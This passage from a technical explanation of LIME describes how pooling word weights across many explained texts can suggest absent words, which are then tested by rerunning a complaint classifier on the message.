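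The original LIME paper provides the basis for such a list. Ribeiro and colleagues add up the absolute values of each word's weights over all the explained texts and take the square root as the word's score. They then select a few texts whose explanations cover as many high-scoring words as possible. With the complaint classifier, only "thanks" would score above zero, so the first text selected would contain it. They meant to help people judge a whole model by reading a few explanations, not to supplement the explanation of a single text.

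The way the program averages the weights matters. Over the 30 messages that contain "thanks", the word's average weight is −0.8, which is the effect of adding it. Counting the other 70 messages as zeros gives −0.24. With the sign reversed, this is the difference between the invoice message's output of 0.9 and the average output of 0.66, which matches the formula that compares a text with the average text. The −0.8 figure is more useful to someone who wants to know what would have changed this result.

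Pooling recovers an absent word only if some of the other texts contain it. A word that occurs in one message in a thousand has about a 10% chance of appearing among 100 messages. A weight from one context may also be wrong in another, since "bad" counts against a film in most reviews but not in "not bad". The pooled list therefore works best as a source of candidates. The program can add each candidate to the message, run the classifier again and report the actual change. This takes one run per candidate and position, which is few compared with the 500,000 runs needed to explain 100 messages with 5,000 perturbations each.

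The candidates come from other texts, so the list does not depend on what this message contains or how the model classified it. Pooling, followed by a test on the instance, therefore addresses the problem of absent features more directly than most elaborate methods do. It would help little with the office assistant that missed the message about Room 9, because that message matters to only one question and explanations of other questions would probably never include it.
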